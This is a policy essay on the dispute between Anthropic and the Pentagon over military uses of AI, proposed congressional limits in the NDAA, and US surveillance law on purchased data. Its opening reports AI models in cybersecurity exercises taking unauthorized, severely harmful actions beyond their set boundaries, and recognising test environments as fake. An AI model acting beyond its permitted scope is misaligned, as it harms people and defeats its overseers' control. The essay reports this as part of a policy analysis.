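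The evidence is still indirect. The models had instructions to attack something, and they ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its commercial products. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Nobody measured how often a model misidentifies a vehicle or a person, or compared its errors with those of soldiers or existing weapon software. Engineers could also use separate software to confine a weapon to an area, so that its behavior wouldn't depend on the model retaining an order, although the exercises were supposed to have an outer boundary too, and it failed. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorized actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

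Newer models did better in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior, and the models correctly believed the environment was fake. These rates are therefore weak evidence of how often the models would cause harm in the field, but a third of runs is still far too many for an unsupervised system.

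The incidents also show a gap in Anthropic's own limits. They involved offensive cyber operations, which the company's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed. If limits should depend on how reliable a model is, the September findings apply most directly to cyberattacks that a model runs by itself, and neither of the two exceptions clearly covers those.

These incidents also weaken the claim to special knowledge. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe, and the company could not find a single cause. Its explanation changed within six weeks. After *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) came out in July, Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. Its warnings should be taken seriously because it understands Claude better than the Pentagon does, but it doesn't understand Claude well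 enough to say exactly where safe use ends.

### Conscience

Amodei wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to the Pentagon's terms. He was applying a principle from his January essay, that democracies should use AI for national defense in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He considers mass domestic surveillance entirely illegitimate but finds autonomous weapons a harder case, because a country such as Ukraine or Taiwan may need them to survive.

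His main fear about these weapons is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". A leader who wants to turn an army on the population currently needs many soldiers to cooperate, and some will refuse. A drone army might need only a handful of operators. Better models make weapons more reliable, which lowers the risk of hitting the wrong person but raises the risk that the weapons will faithfully carry out the wrong person's orders.

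Emil Michael answered, also on CBS News, that "at some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing". Amodei could agree and still object, because a fully autonomous weapon removes the judgment of trained troops. Catholic theologians have also backed Anthropic, telling the appeals court that its position conforms with Catholic teaching, as Foretek reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026).

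Others find the two limits too modest for a stand on conscience. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues call them "quite minimal" in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*. The surveillance limit presumably leaves the military free to monitor everyone outside the United States. The weapons limit may not cover a model that proposes targets for an officer to approve, even if the officer has little chance to check them. Amodei openly supports lawful foreign intelligence work, so the surveillance limit is a protection for citizens against their own government, not a general objection to spying. His position is coherent, but it is a political view about democracy, and equally conscientious people would put the limits elsewhere.

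### Until the law catches up

In the January essay, Amodei illustrates how the law lags behind AI by imagining a government that records every conversation held in public. He thinks this would probably be constitutional. Until recently the recordings would have been nearly useless because nobody could listen to them all, but a model could transcribe them and work out the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens. He says he would support new civil liberties legislation, and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

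On this view, the company's limits are a stopgap. Fortune reported that Amodei acknowledged it is not tenable in the long term for a private company to decide these issues, and said that Congress must, though it acts slowly. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment similarly told Axios (*AI's mass surveillance problem*) that a democracy should not want either the Pentagon or a company to write the rules. Horowitz, however, told Axios that Pentagon policy on AI and autonomous weapons was sufficient, and that the dispute was more about "personalities and politics".

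A stopgap limit also needs an end point, and Anthropic has not said what would count as one. If Congress held hearings on data purchases and decided to allow them, Amodei would have to either accept that decision or keep the limit as a matter of conscience. Only accepting it would be consistent with his claim that Congress should decide.

### How punishment affects other suppliers

On October 20, 2026, 17 former national security officials asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear Anthropic's case. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and two former national security advisers, Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, according to MeriTalk. The officials objected to the Pentagon's procedure and argued that no developer can keep a promise to build its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". They expected this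 to affect other companies' negotiations with the government, and warned that future administrations could punish any company that "falls out of favor".

Dorsey and colleagues had made a similar prediction in February. They wrote that if Anthropic gave way, other defense suppliers could decide that responsible design is bad business, and the slow United Nations talks on autonomous weapons could stall.

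The logic is sound, but there is little evidence of the effect so far. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts contain limits, so the designation did not frighten every supplier into dropping them. Companies may instead have learned to keep quiet about their limits, which would be bad for the Pentagon too. According to Anthropic's filing in the case, the Pentagon's lawyers told the appeals court that their "true concern" was limits that Anthropic might secretly train into Claude before delivery. A supplier that expects to be punished for writing a limit into a contract has more reason to train it into the model, where the buyer's tests may not find it.

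### Chief executives are unelected

Amodei partly agrees with Michael's complaint that company limits are undemocratic. His January essay names AI companies among the actors who might misuse AI to seize power. He notes that they lack the legitimacy of a state and says their governance deserves a lot of scrutiny. On the Pentagon dispute, he replies that the exceptions cover two "high-level usage areas" and give Anthropic no part in operational decisions.

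The reply works as long as the government can buy from another company, which was hard while Claude was the only frontier model approved for classified settings. The objection is much weaker now that the Pentagon has agreements with eight companies, but it would become stronger again if one supplier got far ahead of the others.

### Commitments change under commercial pressure

A company can abandon its principles faster than Congress can repeal a law. Google and OpenAI have both loosened past policies. On February 24, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline, Anthropic released a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which deals with catastrophic risks from its models. The company had pledged to stop training new models unless it could guarantee safety measures in advance, and Dorsey and colleagues describe the new text as lower and broader. In *AI Commission Co-Chair Foushee Slams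 Pentagon Pressure on Anthropic Over Mass Surveillance* (2026), Representative Valerie Foushee called reports of a retreat under Pentagon pressure "deeply troubling." The dates alone don't show that the Pentagon caused the change, and the policy is separate from the two exceptions.

The September assessment contains a less publicized example. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on tasks that rewarded stopping at a legitimate obstacle. Employees found the other version much more usable, and the company released that one. Anthropic now says that leaving out those tasks was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. The preferences of ordinary customers influenced how safe the model was, even though nobody broke a promise.

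Anthropic has held firm on the two exceptions, though it says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The pressure has grown since November 19, when the company raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares on the Nasdaq exchange. The next day Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, as the stock fell back toward its offer price, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic's firmness over less than a year is encouraging, but it does not answer Rozenshtein's objection that the rules should not depend on the ethics of "whichever CEO happens to be in charge".

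### Another vendor will supply it

Rozenshtein objects on practical grounds that Anthropic's stance "can't actually constrain the government", which will get unconstrained AI from someone else. The replacement of Claude in Maven has mostly confirmed this, especially since some of the new models are open-weight and the military can run them without anyone's permission.

If another supplier steps in after Anthropic refuses, whether the refusal still achieves its purpose depends on why Anthropic refused. If the reason was conscience, Anthropic has still avoided taking part in something it considers wrong. But if the aim was to protect civilians from an unreliable weapon, the refusal achieves nothing when the weapon simply runs on another company's model, which could be worse.

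A company's refusal can still delay the government, as the Pentagon's slow replacement of Claude shows. A refusal also has more influence when the product is hard to match. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that in May, government lawyers defended the designation in court while other officials looked for a way to adopt Anthropic's Mythos model against cyber threats. The public argument over what the law allows might also never have started if Anthropic had signed. However, none of these effects prevents the government from getting around a company's limits.

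### A company with different politics

Rozenshtein imagines a supplier in 2029 that won't let its model support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. He has in mind xAI, whose Grok model the current administration has put on classified Pentagon networks and in a national nuclear weapons laboratory. The scenario is a problem for anyone who likes Anthropic's limits more than the principle that AI companies may set limits on how their models are used.

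Anthropic's grounds apply to this imagined company to different degrees. Freedom to choose customers would fully justify its refusal, and so would conscience, if its owners sincerely object to the work. Reliability would justify it only if the model made dangerous mistakes on asylum files, which outsiders could test. The stopgap argument would not justify it, because Congress has already legislated on asylum and civil rights. Someone who supports Anthropic on the first two grounds must therefore also accept the other company's refusal and count on the government finding another supplier.

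## The case for limits written by Congress

A statute applies to an agency whichever AI model the agency uses, and no president can repeal it alone. An AI company's refusal, by contrast, stops working once the government finds another supplier, and a successor can cancel a president's limits. Rozenshtein bases the case for Congress largely on the durability of statutes.

His other reason is that reasonable people disagree about the trade-offs in these decisions. A model that sifts publicly available information might find real threats, but its use could also become mass domestic surveillance. Autonomous weapons might sometimes reduce harm to both soldiers and civilians. Engineers can measure how often a weapon misidentifies a bus as a tank, but they have no special standing to decide how many such errors are acceptable. Castro likewise argues that neither executive pressure nor private contract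 terms should settle such questions. He wants Congress to clarify the legal boundaries and the Pentagon to write a doctrine on human control, auditing and accountability.

This argument supports letting Congress decide, but Congress could decide badly. A law explicitly allowing bulk purchases of location data would outlast the current president just as a ban would.

### How Congress could set a limit

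Congress can control what the military buys, and it often does so through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the fiscal 2019 act effectively banned the government from using the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE, and the fiscal 2026 act bans foreign AI products such as DeepSeek. But excluding a supplier also rules out acceptable uses of its model. Congress could instead attach conditions to the purchase, such as requiring the system to log every query about a person in the United States.

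Rozenshtein also suggests rules on what sellers must or must not build into AI systems for the government. These rules could help either side of the dispute, since Congress could require models to refuse certain requests or forbid sellers to train in refusals they have not disclosed. The Pentagon said it was worried about undisclosed refusals in Claude.

A ban on spending is simpler to write. The Senate Armed Services Committee's fiscal 2027 bill forbids the use of funds it authorizes for any activity that recognizes Russian sovereignty over Ukrainian territory, and a similar clause could restrict a use of AI. But such a clause applies only to the money in that year's act, so Congress has to renew it, whereas a section added to the permanent US Code stays in force until a later Congress removes it.

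Congress has also used recent NDAAs to require briefings, annual reports and notices of waivers concerning the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. To make officials comply, the Senate's fiscal 2027 bill restricts travel for some of them until they meet set objectives, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). Without reports, Congress would struggle to know whether its other rules were working, though reports don't stop anything by themselves.

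### Why the limits go into the defense bill

Most AI bills never get a vote of their own, but the NDAA nearly always does. The fiscal 2027 bill is the 66th in an annual series. The NDAA contains military pay raises and weapons programs that members of both parties want, so a provision that survives into the final text will probably become law. The Nunn-Lugar program, one of the most successful efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, began as a proposed amendment to an NDAA.

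The fiscal 2026 NDAA had nearly two dozen AI provisions. Many were meant to speed up adoption, and others required the Pentagon to write its own standards. In February, Rozenshtein complained that Congress had still not made substantive rules about which military uses of AI are allowed.

A drawback of using the NDAA is that members cannot vote on the AI limits separately from the rest of the bill, which in 2026 included record defense spending during a war with Iran.

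### The separate bills of 2026

By June 2026, senators had introduced six bills on military AI, and Just Security compared them clause by clause. Most concern autonomous weapon systems, which Pentagon policy defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

- **The AI Guardrails Act** (Elissa Slotkin) consists almost entirely of three bans. The Pentagon could not use AI in a decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It could not use AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, nor let an autonomous weapon use lethal force without appropriate human judgment. The defense secretary could waive the weapons ban in "extraordinary circumstances", but only if the system made no more errors than trained human operators doing similar work.
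- **The Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act** (Chris Coons and Jack Reed) would set up reviews before the military develops or fields autonomous weapons and related AI. It exempts some systems from those reviews, including weapons under continuous human supervision that the secretary finds "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives, as long as Congress receives notice and doesn't object. A summary on the bill-tracking service BillTrack50, apparently of this bill, also lists bans on AI-initiated nuclear launches and on certain AI surveillance in the country without a warrant. Unguided munitions and unarmed platforms are among its exceptions.
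- **The HALO Act** (Adam Schiff) would make a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. Operators would have to be able to shut a system down, and testers would have to try it in realistic settings with civilians present.
- **The Secure and Accountable Military AI Act** (Kirsten Gillibrand) would ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons as well as their launch. It would require records that auditors can check for high-consequence uses and send uncertain outputs to a human. The Pentagon could delay telling Congress about some of these uses if immediate disclosure would endanger national security.
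- **The Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act** (Mark Kelly) would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions and train operators to work with AI.
- **The WARP Act** (Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton) bans nothing, but would make the Pentagon study whether troops lose skills when they rely on AI.

The bills differ most in how much of the targeting process they cover. The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026), as introduced, also applies to "semi-autonomous" weapon systems in which AI only recommends or prioritizes targets for a person to approve. Most of the prohibitions in the other bills don't cover this use of AI. It may be the more important use to cover today, because the military reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its Iran campaign, and an officer approving targets at that pace has little time to question any of them.

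Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), makes the most serious attempt to define human control. It defines "ultimate human responsibility" as a commander's or operator's ability "to exercise informed human agency". That person must understand the context in which the weapon operates and be able to supervise it, intervene or stop it. This definition is more useful than a requirement for a human "in the loop", but it does not specify how many seconds a person needs to make an informed decision about each target.

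Slotkin's error-rate condition is easier to test. In early trials, the Pentagon's Maven system correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its score fell to 30% in snow. A weapon with those results would not qualify for a waiver. The military would still have to decide whose errors to compare and in what weather, and the comparison would not measure how many more targets a machine might attack than a person.

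The broader frontier-AI bills, such as the FRONTIER Act and the proposed SAFE AI Act, mainly regulate the companies that develop models rather than the government's use of them.

### The Senate committee's version

On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a fiscal 2027 NDAA. Its AI text largely follows the Coons-Reed bill and includes substantial parts of Kelly's, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The committee's Republican majority accepted the language into the base text, which suggests that limits on military AI are less partisan than the list of sponsors would indicate.

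The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) aims first to promote AI. Under the bill, Pentagon policy is "to maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, and the committee kept that phrase. The committee also directed the Pentagon to deploy AI agents "at scale and speed", with security standards for them.

Section 1647 sets conditions on autonomous weapons and on AI used in targeting. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Systems must let people intervene and take manual control, and must record the data and logic behind each selection of a target. Reviewers would sort systems into two tiers of risk, each with its own required level of human judgment. The military would have to test systems in realistic conditions, train operators to question and override them, and record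 failures and near misses in a central repository. Section 1653 requires regulations that keep an accountable human chain of command over every weapon.

The committee's bill bans the same three uses as Slotkin's: AI decisions to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, certain domestic surveillance, and lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. Unlike Slotkin's, it doesn't let the secretary waive the weapons ban, so it is stricter on paper. The committee left out Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting. Liang finds the bill's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in the other Democratic bills.

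### The House version

The House bill leaves more to the Pentagon, which would write the actual rules. Section 1524 orders the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and lists subjects the update must cover, including human responsibility, testing, audits and ways for people to intervene.

The House text would broaden the directive by requiring it to cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called the extension to mission planning a "big change". Trump had already ordered a rewrite of the directive, so the House would be adding topics to a revision already under way.

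Section 1502 would set up a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Like section 1524, it came from Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat. On procurement, the subcommittee draft in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* called for a framework for quickly bringing new models onto Pentagon platforms. Neither Liang nor Just Security reports a ban on domestic surveillance in the House bill.

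### Whether these texts would settle the dispute

The Senate's bans cover the same subjects as Anthropic's two exceptions but would not necessarily forbid the same things. The weapons ban depends on "appropriate" human judgment, a phrase that Pentagon policy already uses but has never clearly defined. A commander who sends a weapon into an area and lets it choose targets there might meet that standard, though Anthropic would probably call the weapon fully autonomous.

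The warrant condition that BillTrack50 describes would stop the practice Amodei worries about most if it stays in the final text and covers the analysis of data that agencies have bought. The ban would not affect that practice if "surveillance" means only collecting the data. The ban would presumably cover the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, but it would not bind the FBI or immigration agencies, which are outside that department.

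The committees' summaries of their AI provisions do not mention the "any lawful use" clause either. Congress could leave that clause in every contract and still change what it permits, because any use a statute forbids is unlawful. This is the main appeal of legislation for someone who agrees with the Pentagon that suppliers should not set the rules.

### The votes and the position in December 2026

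The House Armed Services Committee approved its bill 44 to 12, but the full House passed it only 216 to 212, on July 22. The floor fight was largely about other things. The House rejected the first set of terms for debate, and the second set attached a contested voter eligibility bill to the NDAA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

The Senate committee had approved its version 18 to 9. On July 14 the full Senate voted 50 to 46 to limit debate on taking it up, short of the 60 votes needed. Democrats objected to the level of spending and the conflict with Iran, according to the law firm Holland & Knight in Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) lists several more attempts to bring the bill up that month, the last on July 27, but the full Senate never passed it.

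Committee staff began merging the two versions in September anyway. The chair and senior opposition member of each armed services committee planned to start negotiating the remaining issues in late November. Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the Senate committee, expected the bill to be settled together with defense spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. The temporary funding law runs out on December 11.

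By December 4, the final text was due within days, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills restricting exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It was not yet public whether the Senate's limits on military AI had survived.

Provisions often disappear in the last stage of negotiation. In 2025 negotiators removed a measure that would have given US companies first claim on AI chips, after the chipmaker Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. The White House can also lose at this stage. Negotiators that year left out a proposal to override state AI laws, which Trump had backed, MeriTalk reported. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, had urged lawmakers in October to put robust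 limits in the final bill.

### Whether Congress can make its limits hold

Congress has the authority to set these limits. It already regulates weapons purchases, intelligence collection and the conduct of contractors. Its ability to detect breaches is much less certain.

Members of the defense committees can receive classified information that a supplier or a journalist cannot. The Senate committee and all but one of its subcommittees wrote the bill in closed session. Closed sessions let members discuss secret programs, but they also keep voters from learning who weakened the surveillance language and why. The committees still depend mostly on what the Pentagon tells them. The Senate's incident repository would record system failures, unintended behavior and near misses, so it might never include a forbidden search of Americans' data that worked as intended.

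The Pentagon's own testers may not fill the gap. The Senate bill relies on the department's operational testing office to confirm that systems work in realistic conditions, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. A less prominent clause in the bill might help more. It orders the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, to examine the Pentagon's nondisclosure agreements and its protections for whistleblowers, on whom any limit inside classified systems largely depends.

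Judging a frontier model also takes technical knowledge. In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that when an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry, government and intelligence to find out what happened and advise Congress. This could work quickly, but those contacts may come from the companies and agencies Congress is trying to check. Permanent technical staff with security clearances would be more independent.

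Committee boundaries make it harder to write one law for both weapons and surveillance. The armed services committees control the NDAA, while the judiciary and intelligence committees oversee much of surveillance law. This may be one reason the surveillance clause is less specific. The chip bills needed the Senate Banking Committee chairman's approval before they could go into the package, and a stronger surveillance clause might need similar approvals. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions.

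Congress's slowness is a problem only for some kinds of limits. Defense authorization acts have become law an average of 45 days after the fiscal year begins, and agencies then need time to write regulations. The fiscal 2026 NDAA doesn't require the Pentagon to finish assessing its major AI systems until January 2028, while companies release new frontier models many times a year. A statute that set a minimum test score could be out of date before it took effect. But a ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon applies to any model, and Slotkin's comparison with human operators would also remain usable as models improve.

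The executive can also act while Congress negotiates. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that on December 3 the Pentagon published a schedule for setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, although support for it in the NDAA looked doubtful. Once a command has staff, contracts and a four-star leader, Congress will find it harder to restrict what the command was built to do.

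More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate in November, which gives members of Congress a reason to act. But a member who votes to restrict a weapon may later have to explain why American troops lacked it. The Senate text is a natural compromise, since it directs the Pentagon to use as much AI as practicable and bans three uses that few politicians would defend in public.

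A veto could still stop the whole bill. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said he was unsure whether Trump would sign a compromise, though Trump had not named the AI limits or anything else as grounds for a veto. The Congressional Research Service lists six fiscal years in which defense authorization legislation became law despite a presidential veto. The latest was fiscal 2021, when Congress overrode Trump. Negotiators who want to avoid another veto could soften a clause that the White House dislikes, and the public would see only the softened version.

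### What the November election changes

Democrats won both chambers and will take control on January 3, 2027. Lau and colleagues put the Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. These margins are large, but well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and the Senate majority is also short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. Any new limit on military AI will need some Republican votes or Trump's signature, and probably both.

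More immediately, Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee and Smith its House counterpart, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Reed co-wrote the bill behind the Senate's AI text. Smith has promised to hear more public testimony from senior officials, revive a subcommittee for investigations, and examine contracts awarded to private companies. A chair can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's consent. The public still does not know how the Pentagon's agreements with Anthropic's replacements define surveillance, and Smith could question witnesses about this under oath.

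The change also affects the bargaining over the current bill. If Congress doesn't enact a final NDAA by January 3, both versions expire and the new committees start again. Democrats can therefore hold out for stronger language, but they would have to wait for the new majorities to write the NDAA for fiscal 2028. On the average schedule, that bill and its limits would become law in mid-November 2027, almost two years after Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts.

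## Whether current surveillance law already draws the line

Congress does not need to write a new limit on surveillance if the law already contains one. Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, and Amodei disagree about whether it does, and each is right about some practices. An agency that tapped every phone in Chicago without court orders would break the law, but no court has directly decided whether an agency may buy records of where everyone in the city went. Tokson (2024) found in *Government Purchases of Private Data* that most government bodies that had considered the question treated buying data as a valid way around the Constitution's restrictions.

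### The Fourth Amendment and data that companies hold

The Fourth Amendment forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". A court first asks whether the government carried out a search, then whether the search was reasonable. In a criminal investigation, a reasonable search usually requires a warrant, for which a judge must find probable cause and specify what officers may look through. Officers need no warrant if there was no search, so most of the argument is over what counts as a search.

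Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court has mostly asked whether the government intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. In the 1970s it made a large exception, the third-party doctrine. It held that a bank customer had no such expectation in the checks and deposit slips his bank kept (*United States v. Miller*, 1976), and that a phone subscriber had none in the numbers he dialed (*Smith v. Maryland*, 1979). The Court reasoned that both had voluntarily given the information to a company and taken the risk that the company would pass it on. Applied literally to smartphones, the doctrine would leave almost everything people do on them unprotected.

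The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained records of the cell towers that a robbery suspect's phone connected to over seven days. The Court held that this was a search, because the records revealed so much about the suspect's life and a person can hardly avoid creating them. It also reasoned that following someone for a long time used to be difficult and expensive, so people could reasonably expect the police not to do it. AI makes analyzing records cheaper, much as phones made tracking people cheaper, and a court could extend the same reasoning to AI analysis.

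In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court applied *Carpenter* to much shorter periods. Police investigating a bank robbery had obtained a warrant that required Google to identify phones within 150 meters of the building. Google could locate a phone to within about 20 meters and recorded its location about 720 times a day, compared with 101 in *Carpenter*. The government argued that two hours of such data was too little to count as a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the nine justices, answered that the government could pick any hours from a record of everyone's movements, which gave it "a virtual panopticon". Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result by treating the records as Chatrie's own papers.

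In both cases the government had compelled a company to hand over data. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* points out that *Chatrie* therefore does not address data the government buys. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) argues that the ruling's logic should extend to purchases. If people keep their privacy rights when a phone app records their location, they should not lose those rights because the government paid for the record.

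This is a good argument, but a court could reject it. Brokers sell willingly to anyone who pays, and a judge might see no reason to bar them from selling only to the government. A ruling may also be years away. Agencies keep their purchases secret, so few people know they have anything to challenge, and *Chatrie* reached the Supreme Court seven years after police applied for the warrant.

### Section 702

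The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 governs electronic spying inside the United States for foreign intelligence. Normally an agency needs an order from a special court for each target. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual orders. Instead, the court approves the categories of intelligence and the procedures for choosing targets, for up to a year at a time. Agencies then choose the targets, hundreds of thousands each year according to McDaniel (2026) in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*. US communications companies must hand over the data, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction*.

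When a target writes to someone in the United States, the agency collects that person's messages too. Officials call this incidental collection. Agencies may not target Americans under Section 702, but they can search, or "query", the messages they already hold for an American's name without a warrant. FBI analysts improperly ran queries related to the racial justice protests of 2020 and the Capitol riot of January 2021, according to LEX 18's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*. Officials say they have since reduced the number of improper queries and that requiring a warrant would be cumbersome and legally unnecessary.

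The query rules are the clearest example of US law governing what an agency does with data after collecting it. They were written for an analyst who types in a name, and they already fit some software poorly. An unpublished surveillance court ruling reportedly criticized agencies for using filters to narrow broad results down to particular people, including Americans, without logging this as a query. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* points out that such searches would escape audits and the annual count of queries. A frontier model could make the problem much larger by reading a whole batch of messages and reporting on the Americans in them without anyone entering a name.

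Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but surveillance under it continues because the statute lets an existing court certification remain in effect until it expires. The current one lasts until March 17, 2027. Congress had postponed the law's deadline twice since April. Negotiations broke down when Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with no national security background, as acting director of national intelligence, and Democrats refused to extend the law.

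In November the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not caused a substantial drop in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702*. He still wanted Congress to act soon, in case companies stopped complying. In April the House had passed an extension to 2029 with monthly reviews of the FBI's searches for information about Americans, but the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up.

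Congress had not renewed the law by late November, when Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said a renewal could pass that year only as part of a larger bill. Some supporters wanted to attach it to the annual defense bill, the NDAA, but Adam Smith opposed doing so. More than two dozen advocacy groups also objected in a letter, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*. Attaching the renewal to the NDAA would deny members a separate vote on requiring warrants.

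### Executive Order 12333 and the Pentagon's manual

Much US intelligence work falls outside FISA, including most interception abroad. Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, governs this work. Under the order, agencies handle information about "US persons", mainly citizens and permanent residents, according to procedures that the attorney general has approved. The Pentagon's procedures, which cover the National Security Agency, are in DoD Manual 5240.01.

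These procedures are loosest for "publicly available information", which intelligence agencies define to include anything the public can get "by subscription or purchase". A file showing where a person's phone was every day last year can therefore fall into the same category as a newspaper article if a data broker would sell it to anyone.

Agencies still need an authorized purpose for collecting such a file. Under their policies, they also consider the amount, proportion and sensitivity of the information about US persons in it. A conscientious lawyer could use these constraints to stop a purchase. But like the Pentagon's weapons rules, they are policies that the executive branch can rewrite by itself.

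### What agencies have admitted about buying data

Commercially available information is data that anyone, including a government agency, can buy from a broker. Brokers sell records of people's credit, insurance claims, purchases, web browsing and phone movements. The fullest official account of how intelligence agencies use such data is ODNI (2022), a report by outside advisers to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. The government released a partly declassified version in June 2023.

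The advisers wrote that agencies were acquiring "a significant amount" of this information. They contrasted it with the data in *Carpenter*, under which police generally need a warrant to get one person's location history from a phone company. But the same kind of information about millions of Americans is openly for sale, and agencies' policies allowed them to buy it. In the past, an agency could have learned such things, if at all, only by investigating a particular person for a reason. CBS News quoted the advisers' warning that, even with proper controls, purchased data could increase government power to levels that "may exceed our constitutional traditions".

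Baumohl (2023) emphasizes in *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies’ Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform* that the agencies also did not know how much of this data they held or what they were doing with it. Without a list of its datasets, an agency cannot reliably promise that nobody is running a model on them. According to The Record, Michael Morell, a former CIA deputy director, has said that if the agency had collected some of this information by traditional methods, "we'd keep it in a safe."

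The agencies accepted the panel's advice. ODNI's *Statement on the Intelligence Community’s Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) announced a system for cataloging purchases and stricter handling of "Sensitive CAI". It also conceded that harmless-looking data can raise serious privacy concerns once someone combines it and analyzes it with advanced tools, as Amodei would argue two years later.

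It is unclear whether that framework is still in force, according to FedScoop's *Privacy advocates sound alarm on ‘data broker loophole’ used by FBI* (2026), and law enforcement agencies have not published anything similar. On March 18, 2026, Senator Ron Wyden asked FBI Director Kash Patel to promise not to buy Americans' location data. Patel replied that the bureau does buy commercially available information, in line with the Constitution and the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, and that this information had produced valuable intelligence. An FBI spokesperson later said Patel had not said the purchases included Americans' location data. In 2023, the previous director testified that, to his knowledge, the FBI was not then buying location data derived from internet advertising, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Kash Patel Admits the FBI Is Buying Private Data on Americans*. Outsiders therefore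 cannot tell whether the FBI's practice has changed.

### A worked example with a million people

Suppose a Pentagon intelligence agency buys three months of phone location and advertising data on a million people in the United States and has a model write a profile of each person.

If the agency were investigating crimes, it would normally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over the location records. No court has decided whether it needs one to buy them. The FISA court has no role because the agency isn't intercepting messages or compelling a company to help. Under the Pentagon's own procedures, the agency needs an authorized purpose and has to consider the volume and sensitivity of the data. Records of a million people's movements are both extensive and sensitive, so one lawyer might refuse the purchase and another might approve it with conditions.

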